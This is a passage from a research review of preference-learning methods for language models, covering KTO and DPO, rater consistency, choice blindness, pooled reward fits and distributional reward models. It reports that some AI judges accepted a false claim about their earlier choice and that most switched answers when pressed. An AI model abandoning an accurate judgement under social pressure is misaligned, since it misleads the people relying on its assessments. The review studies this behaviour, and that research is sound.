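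Ethayarajh and colleagues also prove that fitting preferences does not necessarily maximize the value people perceive. Adding 5 to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves all the Bradley-Terry probabilities unchanged, but it can turn losses into gains if the reference point stays fixed. If the reference point is instead the average reward of the possible answers to that prompt, it also rises by 5, and every gain and loss stays the same.

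A footnote in the paper explains that "human-aware" is an analogy with "hardware-aware" computing methods, which engineers design around the limits of a machine, and does not mean that a simple loss fully captures human behavior. On this more modest reading, prospect theory suggested a shape for a loss, and experiments have to show whether that shape helps. The paper's conclusion makes the stronger claim that these losses work in part because they reflect human biases.

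### Noisy labels as a rival explanation

KTO's advantage may come from how it handles unreliable labels. The gradient from one label on an answer's log-probability has magnitude λ × β × σ(1 − σ), where σ is the logistic function evaluated at β(r − z₀), r is the log-ratio and z₀ is the reference point. This shrinks toward zero as r moves far from z₀ in either direction. If an answer has a thumbs-up but the model has moved strongly against it, the label may be a mistake, and it has little effect on KTO training. In DPO, the labels that most contradict the model have the largest effect. The 10% lapse rate in Christiano and co-authors' early work on human preferences protects against such labels in a similar way to KTO.

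Ethayarajh and colleagues offer this explanation and warn that KTO could also ignore labels that are correct but hard to learn. It is unclear how often the effect matters. With β = 0.1, an example whose log-ratio is 10 nats below the reference point still gets 79% of the maximum gradient weight, and the weight falls to 1% only at about 60 nats below.

A second statistical explanation does not depend on extreme log-ratios. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, study losses for which ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) is always the same constant K. If a fraction ε of labels are wrong at random, the average loss is

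(1 − ε) × ℓ(z) + ε × ℓ(−z) = (1 − 2ε) × ℓ(z) + ε × K.

As long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, the errors only rescale the loss and add a constant, so they don't change which rewards minimize it. Nishimori and colleagues extend the result to errors that are more common in one direction, but the error rates must not depend on which answers are being compared. A rater who is fooled only by long answers would violate that condition.

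The curve 1 − σ has this symmetry, while DPO's logistic loss does not. Nishimori and colleagues apply the idea to preference pairs, but the same algebra works for single answers in KTO if the reference point is fixed and λ_D = λ_U, since unequal weights break the symmetry. Symmetry fits the ablations better than loss aversion does, because equal weights did best overall and switching to the ln σ curve removed most of the benefit.

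Symmetry cannot fully explain the results, because the straight-line version of KTO is also symmetric and its BBH score collapsed to 6.1. A straight line never flattens, so training keeps pushing just as hard on answers the model has already learned. The results may require both symmetry and a curve that flattens. Prospect theory predicts this flattening, but any bounded loss also flattens.

### Later comparisons of KTO

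Independent tests have not reproduced KTO's large lead over DPO. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) compared about 17 algorithms on summarization and on helpful, harmless dialogue. It used 2-billion-parameter models, more than 3,500 training runs, and the same tuning budget for each algorithm. KTO was not among the top performers, which were IPO, DPO, GRPO, an older reinforcement learning method called REINFORCE, and a method that imitates the best of several sampled answers.

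IPO's place on that list is hard to reconcile with the theory of human-aware losses, which requires a value function that never decreases. If the rejected answer is the reference point, as in the proof for DPO, IPO breaks this rule because its squared loss also penalizes gaps wider than the target.

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K with identical code for every method. KTO scored higher than DPO with 1.5 billion parameters (51.2% to 49.1%) but lower with 7 billion (80.2% to 83.9%). Li separately tested 19 alternatives to DPO, with five runs each on the smaller model, and none was significantly better. KTO's average lead over DPO in that test was 0.7 points, compared with 13.5 points on the same benchmark in 2024.

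These tests used preference pairs that the model generated itself, so they show little about human feedback. Li also used the same learning rate for KTO and DPO, although Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend one two to ten times higher for KTO. But the original experiments also used DPO's learning rate for both methods, and KTO still did better.

SimPO, a loss with no reference model, fails the test that excluded SLiC from the human-aware losses. In Li's study, it scored lowest of the five offline methods at 1.5 billion parameters, with 38.7%, and highest at 7 billion, with 85.8%. Part of the reversal came from formatting, because the larger SimPO model was especially reliable at putting its answers in the form the evaluation required.

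Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, tested how well preference tuning carries over to a new domain. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, then had it summarize news articles. An AI judge preferred the KTO model's summaries to the reference summaries 51.1% of the time, compared with 38.3% for DPO. When the initial fine-tuning also included news articles, DPO did better, with 68.5% compared with 55.4% for KTO.

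Changing the data made a larger difference than changing the loss. When Karouzos and colleagues used news summaries written by a larger model as the preferred answers in training, KTO reached 83.0% and DPO 78.5%. Supervised fine-tuning on the same summaries, with no preference loss, reached 83.4%.

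## How consistent raters are

A preference loss takes its labels as given, however careful the rater was. Researchers measure consistency in two ways. Agreement between raters is how often two people make the same choice on the same pair. Self-agreement, or test-retest reliability, is how often one person makes the same choice when shown the pair again.

Suppose 75% of labels favor answer A over B. If every rater picks A with probability 75% each time, two raters agree 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), and a rater who judges the pair twice repeats the first choice equally often. If instead 75% of raters always pick A and the rest always pick B, two raters still agree 62.5% of the time, but every rater repeats their own choice. In general, if errors are independent, the rate at which raters repeat their own choices exceeds the rate at which two raters agree by twice the variance, across raters,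 in the probability of picking A.

Agreement between raters helps test whether one reward can represent everyone whose labels developers pool. A rater's agreement with their own earlier labels helps test whether they have a settled preference and how much their choices vary around it. High agreement of either kind doesn't show that raters are right, because people can share a mistake or repeat their own.

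### Agreement between raters

Two raters who guessed which of two responses was better would agree half the time. Ouyang and colleagues reported agreement of about 73% among the raters who trained InstructGPT. Agreement was about 63% for Anthropic's helpful-harmless data, an early public collection of chatbot comparisons, but that figure is between the company's researchers and its hired raters, according to *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026). *DMoERM* (2024) gives 60% to 75% as the usual range for human preference data.

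Newer agreement rates vary with what people are judging. *TaP* (2025) reports agreement of nearly 80% on a sample of 300 pairs of chatbot answers. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. Agreement was higher on law and science than on the arts and daily life. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judging which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed only 56.0% of the time.

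Measured agreement can also be low because raters are allowed to call a tie. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people judged the same 120 pairs, and in 63% of their disagreements, one person called a tie while the other picked a side. When two people both picked a side, they usually picked the same one. The standard Bradley-Terry loss doesn't account for ties, so developers who use it must discard them or force raters to choose.

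A model can match human raters' choices more often than the raters match each other, although researchers sometimes treat human agreement as the highest accuracy a model can reach. The paper on research reports describes its human agreement rate of 71.4% as a practical upper bound for any model trained on its labels. But a model that always predicted the majority choice of the three experts would match about 85% of their individual labels, because it would match two of the three whenever they disagreed. Similarly, an AI judge in the persuasion study matched the human majority 72.0% of the time, although two people matched each other only 56.0% of the time.

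Developers can raise agreement between raters by changing the task. *DMoERM* describes an experiment with 200 pairs of creative texts, divided into two groups. Raters judged one group directly. For the other, they scored five qualities, such as readability and logic, before giving an overall verdict. Raters agreed more often on the verdicts in this second group. Scoring the qualities may have made raters more careful, but it also focused them all on the same five things, so some of the extra agreement may reflect the researchers' priorities.

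### The same rater, asked again

Few studies have directly measured how often people agree with their own earlier judgments of chatbot answers. In one of the most recent, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Only one answer in each pair drew on personal details about the participant. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

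When raters compared the same answers again, they preferred the same one 68.0% of the time (95% interval roughly 57% to 77%). The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". This difference fits Boltzmann rationality, in which errors become rarer as the gap in value between the answers grows, but with so few comparisons it could be chance. The researchers considered the slight preferences too unreliable, so they tested their reward model only on the strong ones.

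If all pairs were equally difficult and errors were independent, a self-agreement rate of 68% would mean that people pick their usual favorite 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The true figure may be higher than 80%, because participants could answer "about the same", so some changed answers may have been ties rather than reversals.

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 participants from the PRISM study after two years. The participants judged new conversations, so the study does not show how often they would repeat their old choices, but it suggests that individual judgments are partly stable. When GPT-4o simulated each participant, it reproduced the overall ranking of the models, but its agreement with participants' individual judgments was far below a baseline for how consistent people are with themselves.

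### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

Random error is one explanation for a changed answer. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies two others from social science to preference data. One is the non-attitude, an answer from someone who has no opinion but wants to be cooperative or avoid looking ignorant. The idea comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to some political questions had little correlation with their own earlier answers.

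A person forms a constructed preference while answering, from whatever considerations are salient at the time. For example, people choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told it has a 10% mortality rate. The psychologist Paul Slovic reviewed the evidence for such preferences in 1995. Unlike a non-attitude, a constructed preference contains information about what someone cares about, but the answer may not carry over to a new context.

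Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both in PRISM and another data set. In PRISM, participants chatted with language models and scored each answer by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a number from 1 to 100 without displaying it (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*). Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find pairs of items that the same person had rated and that had a similarity score of at least 0.9 out of 1. They called a pair inconsistent if its ratings differed by at least 15 points. Of 683 such pairs, 136 (19.9%) were inconsistent.

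That figure is not a test-retest rate, because only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical answers. In the other 71, the rater was scoring two different texts. Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM rater gave inconsistent scores to 56.4% of similar pairs. That median fits better with a check in their appendix, where the same similarity threshold yields a larger set of 43,933 pairs, 54.9% of them inconsistent. The larger set probably includes different answers to a single prompt, which people ought to score differently.

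The strictest test required the prompt, answer and model to be the same. This left 44 cases, in which the scores differed by 15 to 90 points, with an average difference of 35. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases by whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about the content, whether the answer was clearly good or bad, and whether a rater could reasonably judge it by conflicting standards.

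| Classification | Cases | Example | One person's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A friendly greeting in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's words | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement with a claim about people who lead insurrections | 63, 85 |

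The 57% in the first row is a share of cases that were already inconsistent, so it does not estimate how common non-attitudes are among raters. Ghafouri and colleagues do not give the number of identical items that people rated consistently. All 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, ended up as non-attitudes, but this is partly circular because the researchers had decided that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting.

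The ratings in the "Hello" case may also have depended on the other answers shown. PRISM participants rated the answers to their opening message side by side, so if "Hello" opened each conversation, the same greeting may have looked poor beside a warmer one and perfect beside a broken one. The decoy experiments suggest that people do judge options against the alternatives in this way. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the slider adds noise to each person's ratings because it is more demanding than a simple comparison. A pairwise choice between the greeting and a fixed alternative might have been more stable.

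### Wording, order and the rater's state

Ghafouri and colleagues tested the effect of wording using data from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people each rated the same 150 prompts from 0 (benign) to 100 (extremely harmful). No prompt appeared twice, so they lowered the similarity threshold to 0.7, which gave seven pairs of prompts and 673 pairs of ratings. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 240 of those pairs (35.7%).

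However, the researchers considered only three of the seven pairs to have the same meaning. In the other four, they intended one prompt to be more harmful, for example by asking for more graphic detail. By the classification in their appendix, 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" results came from people who correctly rated the worse prompt more than 15 points higher.

The three equivalent pairs are a better test of consistency. On these, 16.7% of people gave ratings more than 30 points apart. The rate was 24.2% for two requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, 22.2% for two questions about finding security flaws in an app, and 5.0% for two harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs. One person rated one reactor request 100 and the other 0.

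The two questions about app security averaged 48.2 and 49.3, so individual shifts canceled out almost completely. The two reactor requests averaged 79.6 and 64.7, and collecting more ratings would not remove that difference. It could be a wording effect, or people may have seen a real difference between ignoring alarms and suppressing an automatic shutdown. One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent. The experiment also didn't repeat any prompt word for word, so it can't show how many large differences would have appeared with no change in wording.

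The order of options can affect people's choices even when the options are identical. In an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, which Wu describes, people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one, but none mentioned position as a reason. There is little direct evidence on whether raters of text do the same. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar pairs of answers were, then rated some pairs again after a long delay, with the order reversed. Every repeated rating was within one point of the original on a five-point scale, but reversing two texts should not change how similar they are. Kirk and colleagues found stronger position effects in simulated users than in people, so tests on AI judges probably overstate position effects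 in human ratings.

There is even less evidence on how a rater's state affects their choices. Someone who has read distressing material for hours might start to prefer shorter or gentler answers, and a tired rater might stop checking facts. If many raters change in the same direction, their errors won't cancel when developers pool the labels. This hypothesis is plausible, but public preference data seldom include enough information to test it about when each label was given and what the rater had just read.

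### Removing inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether inconsistency changes a group's verdict. They sorted the prompts in PluriHarms into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and gave each rater an inconsistency ratio for each theme:

inconsistency = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / expected variance in a random set of the same person's ratings.

People with below-median ratios gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the rest. In simulated panels of five, where a rating of 50 separated harmful from harmless, the paper reports that removing the less consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The appendix suggests a smaller effect. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, the verdict changed on 17 of 150 prompts (11.3%) when only the more consistent half voted, and on 11 when only the less consistent half voted.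 The 18.6% appears to come from adding these two counts. PluriHarms also includes many borderline prompts by design, so verdicts change more easily than they would on a typical mix.

More fundamentally, the ratio does not measure whether people repeat their judgments. A theme can include both harmless and dangerous prompts, so someone who judges each prompt on its details will give very different ratings within a theme and have a ratio close to 1, while someone who rates everything about self-harm at 90 will have a ratio close to 0. Ghafouri and colleagues treat a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences, but it could equally indicate careful reading. Their result shows that verdicts depend on which raters developers keep, but not that the removed raters were unreliable. The paper also leaves open whether filtering raters this way would improve a reward model.

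### Ratings that conflict with comparisons

Some of the strongest evidence that people construct preferences when asked comes from asking about the same options in different ways. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people often chose a bet with a good chance of a modest win over a bet with a small chance of a large win, yet put a higher price on the second bet. These preference reversals are hard to explain if choosing and pricing both reveal the same underlying value.

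Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, looked for something similar in judgments of chatbot answers. One group of 13 workers rated single answers from 1 to 7, and another group of 13 compared the same answers in pairs. The researchers combined three workers' judgments on each item and turned the ratings into comparisons by counting the higher-rated answer as the winner. The table shows how the two sets of results compared on 500 pairs.

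| | Comparison: equal | Comparison: first answer wins | Comparison: second answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| First answer rated higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Second answer rated higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

Ratings and comparisons gave the same result on only 40.6% of pairs, compared with the 33% expected if the two methods were unrelated. In most mismatches, one method gave a tie and the other picked a winner. The methods picked opposite winners on 14.2% of all pairs, or about a third of the pairs where both picked a winner.

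This resembles a preference reversal, but different people did each task, so it does not show that anyone contradicted themselves. Two groups doing the same task would also have disagreed on some pairs. Bansal and colleagues compared a fourth worker's choices with the majority of the other three and found only 62.7% agreement, counting a tie called by just one side as half agreement. Still, workers' explanations suggest that the format affected what they noticed. In one example, people who compared two answers favored the denser one and found the other dull, while people who rated the dense answer alone penalized it for being hard to read and not following the instructions.

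The feedback format also affected which trained system looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained reward models on ratings or comparisons from GPT-3.5 and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. Human judges then compared the chosen answers with those of an older OpenAI model. The system without a reward model won 33.9% of the time, the one trained on ratings won 39.2%, and the one trained on comparisons won 45.1%. When people instead rated each answer separately, the system trained on ratings did slightly better than the one trained on comparisons. Switching from comparisons to thumbs-up labels may therefore change which answers a reward model scores highly, even if the raters and answers stay the same.

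### Choice blindness

Wu tested whether raters would notice if someone changed their choices. The method comes from experiments in which people chose the more attractive of two faces and then explained their choice while looking at the face they had rejected. Most did not notice that the faces had been switched, a result known as choice blindness.

Wu recruited 50 people online to compare pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpful-harmless data. Each person judged 20 pairs. After some choices, Wu showed them a new page with only the answer they had selected and asked them to explain why it was better. On four trials per person, the page instead showed the rejected answer, under a heading that labeled it as the one they had selected. People reported the swap in 18 of 200 trials, leaving 91% undetected (95% interval 86% to 94%). Thirty-nine participants missed all four swaps.

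In one trial, a participant chose an answer that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then showed the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet. The participant praised it as specific and accurate. But such explanations were not typical. AI models classified the explanations, and Wu checked the results manually:

| Explanation after a swap | Share of trials |
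|---|---|
| Reported the swap | 9.0% |
| Described the answer originally chosen | 34.5% |
| Described the answer shown after the swap | 21.0% |
| Too vague to match either answer | 35.5% |

In more than a third of trials, people did not report the swap but still gave reasons that matched their original choice, so they apparently remembered something about why they had made it. Some also kept their suspicions to themselves. Nine people who reported no swaps during the task described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards.

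A rater could choose the same answer every time and still miss a swap, because both answers addressed the same question, the page no longer showed them side by side, and people usually trust a website to record their clicks. Missing a swap therefore does not show that the first choice was arbitrary. Ordinary preference data also contain the rater's original choice, not a swapped one. For both reasons, the 91% is not an error rate for preference labels.

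Showing people the same pair again and asking them to choose would test whether their first choice was stable, but Wu leaves this to future work. The experiment is better evidence that explanations can be unreliable, since some people gave specific reasons for a choice they hadn't made. When developers ask raters to justify their labels, the justification may not describe what caused the choice.

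Wu then ran a similar test on 15 AI judges, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1, none of which is among the strongest models now. Each judge compared 200 pairs and explained its choices. The experimenter then calmly told the judge that it had preferred the other answer. Nine judges accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time.

The AI judges could reread their earlier answers, unlike the human participants. When Wu had them initially give a label without reasons, acceptance of the claim rose significantly in four of the 15 models, including DeepSeek-R1, where it rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still rejected the claim almost every time. Direct pressure had a much larger effect. When the experimenter correctly stated the model's choice but said the other answer was much better and asked it to reconsider, the median model switched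 its answer 91.4% of the time. AI judges can therefore abandon a choice even when they have an accurate record of it, so replacing human raters with them does not guarantee more stable labels.

### Training on swapped labels

Wu's third experiment tested how wrong labels affect a reward model. Wu reversed a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels on the roughly 161,000 pairs in the helpful-harmless training data, then trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. Accuracy is the share of test pairs on which the reward model agrees with the original label. The reward margin is the average score of the preferred answers minus the average score of the rejected ones.

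For the smaller model, accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. The margin fell much faster, and the fitted curve reached half its original value when 16.3% of labels were reversed, compared with 32.6% for the larger model.

The Bradley-Terry model predicts this pattern, because random reversals pull every choice probability toward 50%, just as random lapses do. If 90% of raters prefer A and 16.3% of labels are reversed, A wins 77% of the time (0.837 × 0.9 + 0.163 × 0.1), so the fitted gap falls from 2.20 to 1.21. The majority still favors A, so accuracy on this pair does not change. For a pair with a 70% majority, the gap falls from 0.85 to 0.55. Retuning β cannot fully undo this, because the larger gap shrinks by a greater proportion.

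A stable accuracy score can therefore hide a change that matters under a KL penalty. Wu also used the smaller models to choose the best of up to 64 answers and scored the selected answers with a reward model trained on the original labels. The benefit shrank as more labels were reversed and vanished at 50%, where the labels contain no information. Yet the model trained with 50% of labels reversed still gave its own selections higher scores as the number of candidates grew. Its rankings had come to depend more on length, so developers who relied on its scores would wrongly conclude that the answers were improving.

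Errors did more damage when they were concentrated on close calls. When Wu reversed the 30% of labels on pairs with the smallest margins, the signal almost disappeared, while reversing the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. If raters are least consistent when two answers are close, as the small test-retest study suggests, tests with random reversals may understate the harm. But Wu chose the error rates rather than estimating them from the human experiment, so these results show how bad labels affect reward models but not how common bad labels are.

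### What random-utility models can absorb

One reply to these findings is that preference models already allow for people changing their minds. In a random-utility model, a rater who picks A on 75% of occasions has a mild preference for A. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this is often the right way to interpret constructed preferences, and that training on such choices can be reasonable. But they object that the model does not distinguish a mild preference from no preference, or random variation from variation caused by wording and order.

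Preference-learning losses easily handle ordinary test-retest errors. If people pick their usual favorite 80% of the time, the reward gap is 1.39, and more labels make the estimate more precise. Non-attitudes, where raters answer without having an opinion, are a partial exception. If nobody has an opinion about a pair, the labels split evenly and the model correctly learns a gap of zero. But suppose that on one topic 60% of raters always prefer the better answer and 40% choose at random. The better answer then wins 80% of the time, for a learned gap of 1.39. If only 10% choose at random on another topic, the better answer wins 95% of the time, and the learned gap rises to 2.94 only because more raters have an opinion.

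A constant order effect requires only a small change to the model. If the first answer gets a bonus of c, the probability of choosing it becomes σ(d + c), where d is the true gap in its favor. Developers can estimate c, or randomize the order and ignore c. If the true gap between the answers is 1 and c = 0.5, the better answer wins 82% of the time when it comes first and 62% when it comes second. The average is 72%, which gives an estimated gap of 0.94. Randomizing therefore preserves the direction of the preference and, in this example, almost all of its size.

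Changes in wording are harder to handle, because the wording of an answer is part of what raters are judging. A rater may prefer "I don't know" to "I can't confirm that" because it is clearer, and the reward should reflect that preference. The reward should not reflect a preference that depends only on what the rater read a moment earlier, but a standard reward model would learn both in the same way.

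If someone reliably chooses A over B but reliably rates B higher, no single reward can explain both results, however large the errors. A model could weight qualities such as accuracy and readability differently for comparisons and ratings, but developers would still have to decide which weights to use. Shared changes in raters' state violate a different assumption, that errors are independent. Noise-corrected losses help only if developers know what form the errors take.

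A developer could measure several of these effects by asking some raters to judge the same pair again, either unchanged or with one feature altered, such as the order or the wording of the question. The unchanged pairs would measure ordinary noise, and any additional disagreement on the altered pairs would come from the alteration. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, a 5% repeat rate adds $250 to a $5,000 labeling budget. They suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is enough to catch someone who clicks at random but not to rank careful raters. A rater whose true self-agreement is 70% could easily score between 50% and 90% on 20 pairs.

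## Many raters treated as one

Repeated labels can separate disagreement between raters from inconsistency within one rater, but few preference datasets include them. Developers usually pool labels from many people and fit a single reward. The fit then treats a lasting difference of opinion as noise in one person's judgment.

Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to B by 1 unit of reward, and 40% prefer B by 5 units. If everyone picks the answer they prefer, A wins 60% of the time. One unsure rater who picks A 60% of the time would produce the same labels. In both cases the Bradley-Terry fit puts A ahead by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. That is correct for the unsure rater, but the mixed group prefers B by an average of 1.4 units.

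The pooled fit improves if raters make mistakes. If both groups follow the Boltzmann formula with b = 1, the first picks A 73% of the time and the second 0.7%. A then wins 44% of comparisons, and the fit puts B ahead by 0.24. People with slight preferences make more errors, so the errors contain some information about how strong their preferences are.

Some raters may also have no preference and pick an answer only because the form requires one. If 20% of raters always pick A and the other 80% toss a coin, A again wins 60% of the time. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous forced choices reveal only the overall share for each answer, not which of these explanations is right. The explanation matters because developers might respond differently to each one, by averaging out noise, personalizing answers for people with lasting differences, or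 having the model ask a question when people have no clear preference.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is or which criterion they were applying. In their example, most users of a college admissions chatbot have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US program for low-income students. Training therefore makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly but greatly harms the students who need it.

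They prove that a pooled Bradley-Terry fit ranks answers by Borda count, the average win rate that also appeared in the discussion of preference cycles. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the best fit, the derivative of the loss with respect to each answer's reward is zero, which means that for every answer x,

average over y of σ(r(x) − r(y)) = average over y of P(x beats y).

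Both averages run over all the answers, and x counts as tying with itself. The right-hand side is x's Borda count. The left-hand side depends on x only through r(x) and increases with r(x), so the answer with the higher Borda count must have the higher reward. The proof works no matter how raters choose, but it assumes unlimited labels, equally frequent pairs, and a model that can give each answer any reward.

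Siththaranjan and colleagues' proof includes an example in which the Borda count disagrees with average utility, the mean of the raters' rewards. The first three rows below show how much each group values each answer. Every rater picks the answer they value more.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of raters | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% of raters | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% of raters | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average utility | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
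| Borda count | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Fitted reward, with C set to 0 | 1.03 | 1.17 | 0 |

A beats both B and C 60% of the time, so its Borda count is (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6)/3, or 0.57. B loses to A but beats C 90% of the time, so its count is (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.9)/3, or 0.60. The fit therefore ranks B first, although most raters prefer A to B and A's average utility is more than twice B's. With a KL coefficient of 0.1 and a reference model that gives all three answers equal probability, the trained model is about four times as likely to produce B as A.

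The Borda count averages each answer's position in the raters' individual rankings, so it ignores how much more a rater values one answer than the next. For the largest group, A's lead of 7 units over B counts no more than B's lead of 1 unit over C. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the Borda count and average utility give the same order if raters' deviations from each answer's average are independent and have the same distribution for every answer, provided that distribution meets a mild condition. In the example, the distributions differ because opinions of A vary widely while everyone gives C the same value. Pooling is therefore safer when all the answers are about equally controversial.

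A better algorithm could not fully solve the problem. Suppose A is worth 4 instead of 10 to the largest group. Every rater would make the same choices as before, but A's average utility would fall to 2.4, below B's. Any method that uses only the choices must rank A and B the same way in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. Halpern and colleagues explain that random errors do not remove this ambiguity unless the probability of a choice is a linear function of the reward gap.

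Average utility is not obviously the right goal either. It requires comparing how strongly different people feel, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The Borda count favors answers that many people find acceptable, which may be sensible compromises or merely bland. But developers who pool labels adopt the Borda count without deciding to, and a routine step in preparing the data can change the rule. Halpern and colleagues note that if developers replace the individual labels on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting, the fitted model ranks answers by how many majority contests they win, which puts A first in the example.

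### Distributional reward models

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each answer a distribution of possible rewards instead of one number. One version uses a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, so that

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. The other version assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced rewards. In the normal version, an answer with a wide distribution wins close to half its comparisons against a broad range of opponents. Answer A in the table fits this pattern, since it wins 60% of the time against both B and C even though B usually beats C.

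They tested both versions on Anthropic's helpful-harmless data, where the hidden context was whether raters judged a pair by helpfulness or harmlessness. The prompts often made it obvious which criterion applied, so they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the other criterion. They then trained reward models based on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

The main test used 187 pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers. Each pair had one safe and one harmful answer. With the distributional models, the researchers scored each answer by the mean and also by the 1st percentile, a cautious score that penalizes answers with wide distributions.

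| Reward model | Labels used | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single reward | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single reward | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal, mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal, 1st percentile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten values, mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten values, 1st percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

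The improvement came from the cautious score, since both distributional models did worse than the single reward when they scored answers by the mean. Harmful answers can look good on helpfulness and bad on harmlessness, which widens their distributions. If a harmful answer has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5, its 1st percentile is −1.5. A safe answer with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has a 1st percentile of −0.2, so the cautious score ranks it higher.

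The models could also be used to detect that the labels mixed two criteria. In the normal version, the answers themselves accounted for 89% of the variation in reward after training on helpfulness labels, 77% after training on harmlessness labels, and 53% after training on both. However, the researchers had deliberately strengthened this hidden context, and it consisted of two known criteria, not differences between people. A cautious score also suits safety better than taste, because it would penalize an unusual poem that some people love and others dislike.

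The width of a fitted distribution depends heavily on the model's assumptions. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, without information about the raters, no estimator in a broad standard class can reliably learn how much a reward gap varies between them. In the example above, the labels are the same whether A is worth 10 or 4 to the largest group, so a distributional model would learn the same distribution for A in both cases.

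### How much disagreement is systematic

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied individual labels from two datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five raters each. They counted a pair as diverging if raters preferred different answers, leaving out pairs on which every rater chose a tie or had only a slight preference. 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one rater on each side thought their choice was significantly better.

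The researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs and classified the likely causes. A pair could have more than one.

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several interpretations | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

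In MultiPref, raters also often disagreed about whether a chatbot should refuse a request and how it should word a refusal. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences, not raters' mistakes. Their analysis is good evidence that disagreement follows recognizable themes, but weaker evidence that it lasts, which only repeated labels could show. The researchers also inferred the causes of disagreement from the text, and they agreed only moderately with each other when classifying them.

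They also tested whether reward models can identify the answer pairs that raters disagree on. For single-reward models, they treated a small reward gap as a sign of disagreement. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, these models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, even when trained on every individual label. This may be partly because a small gap can also mean that raters agree the answers are equally good.

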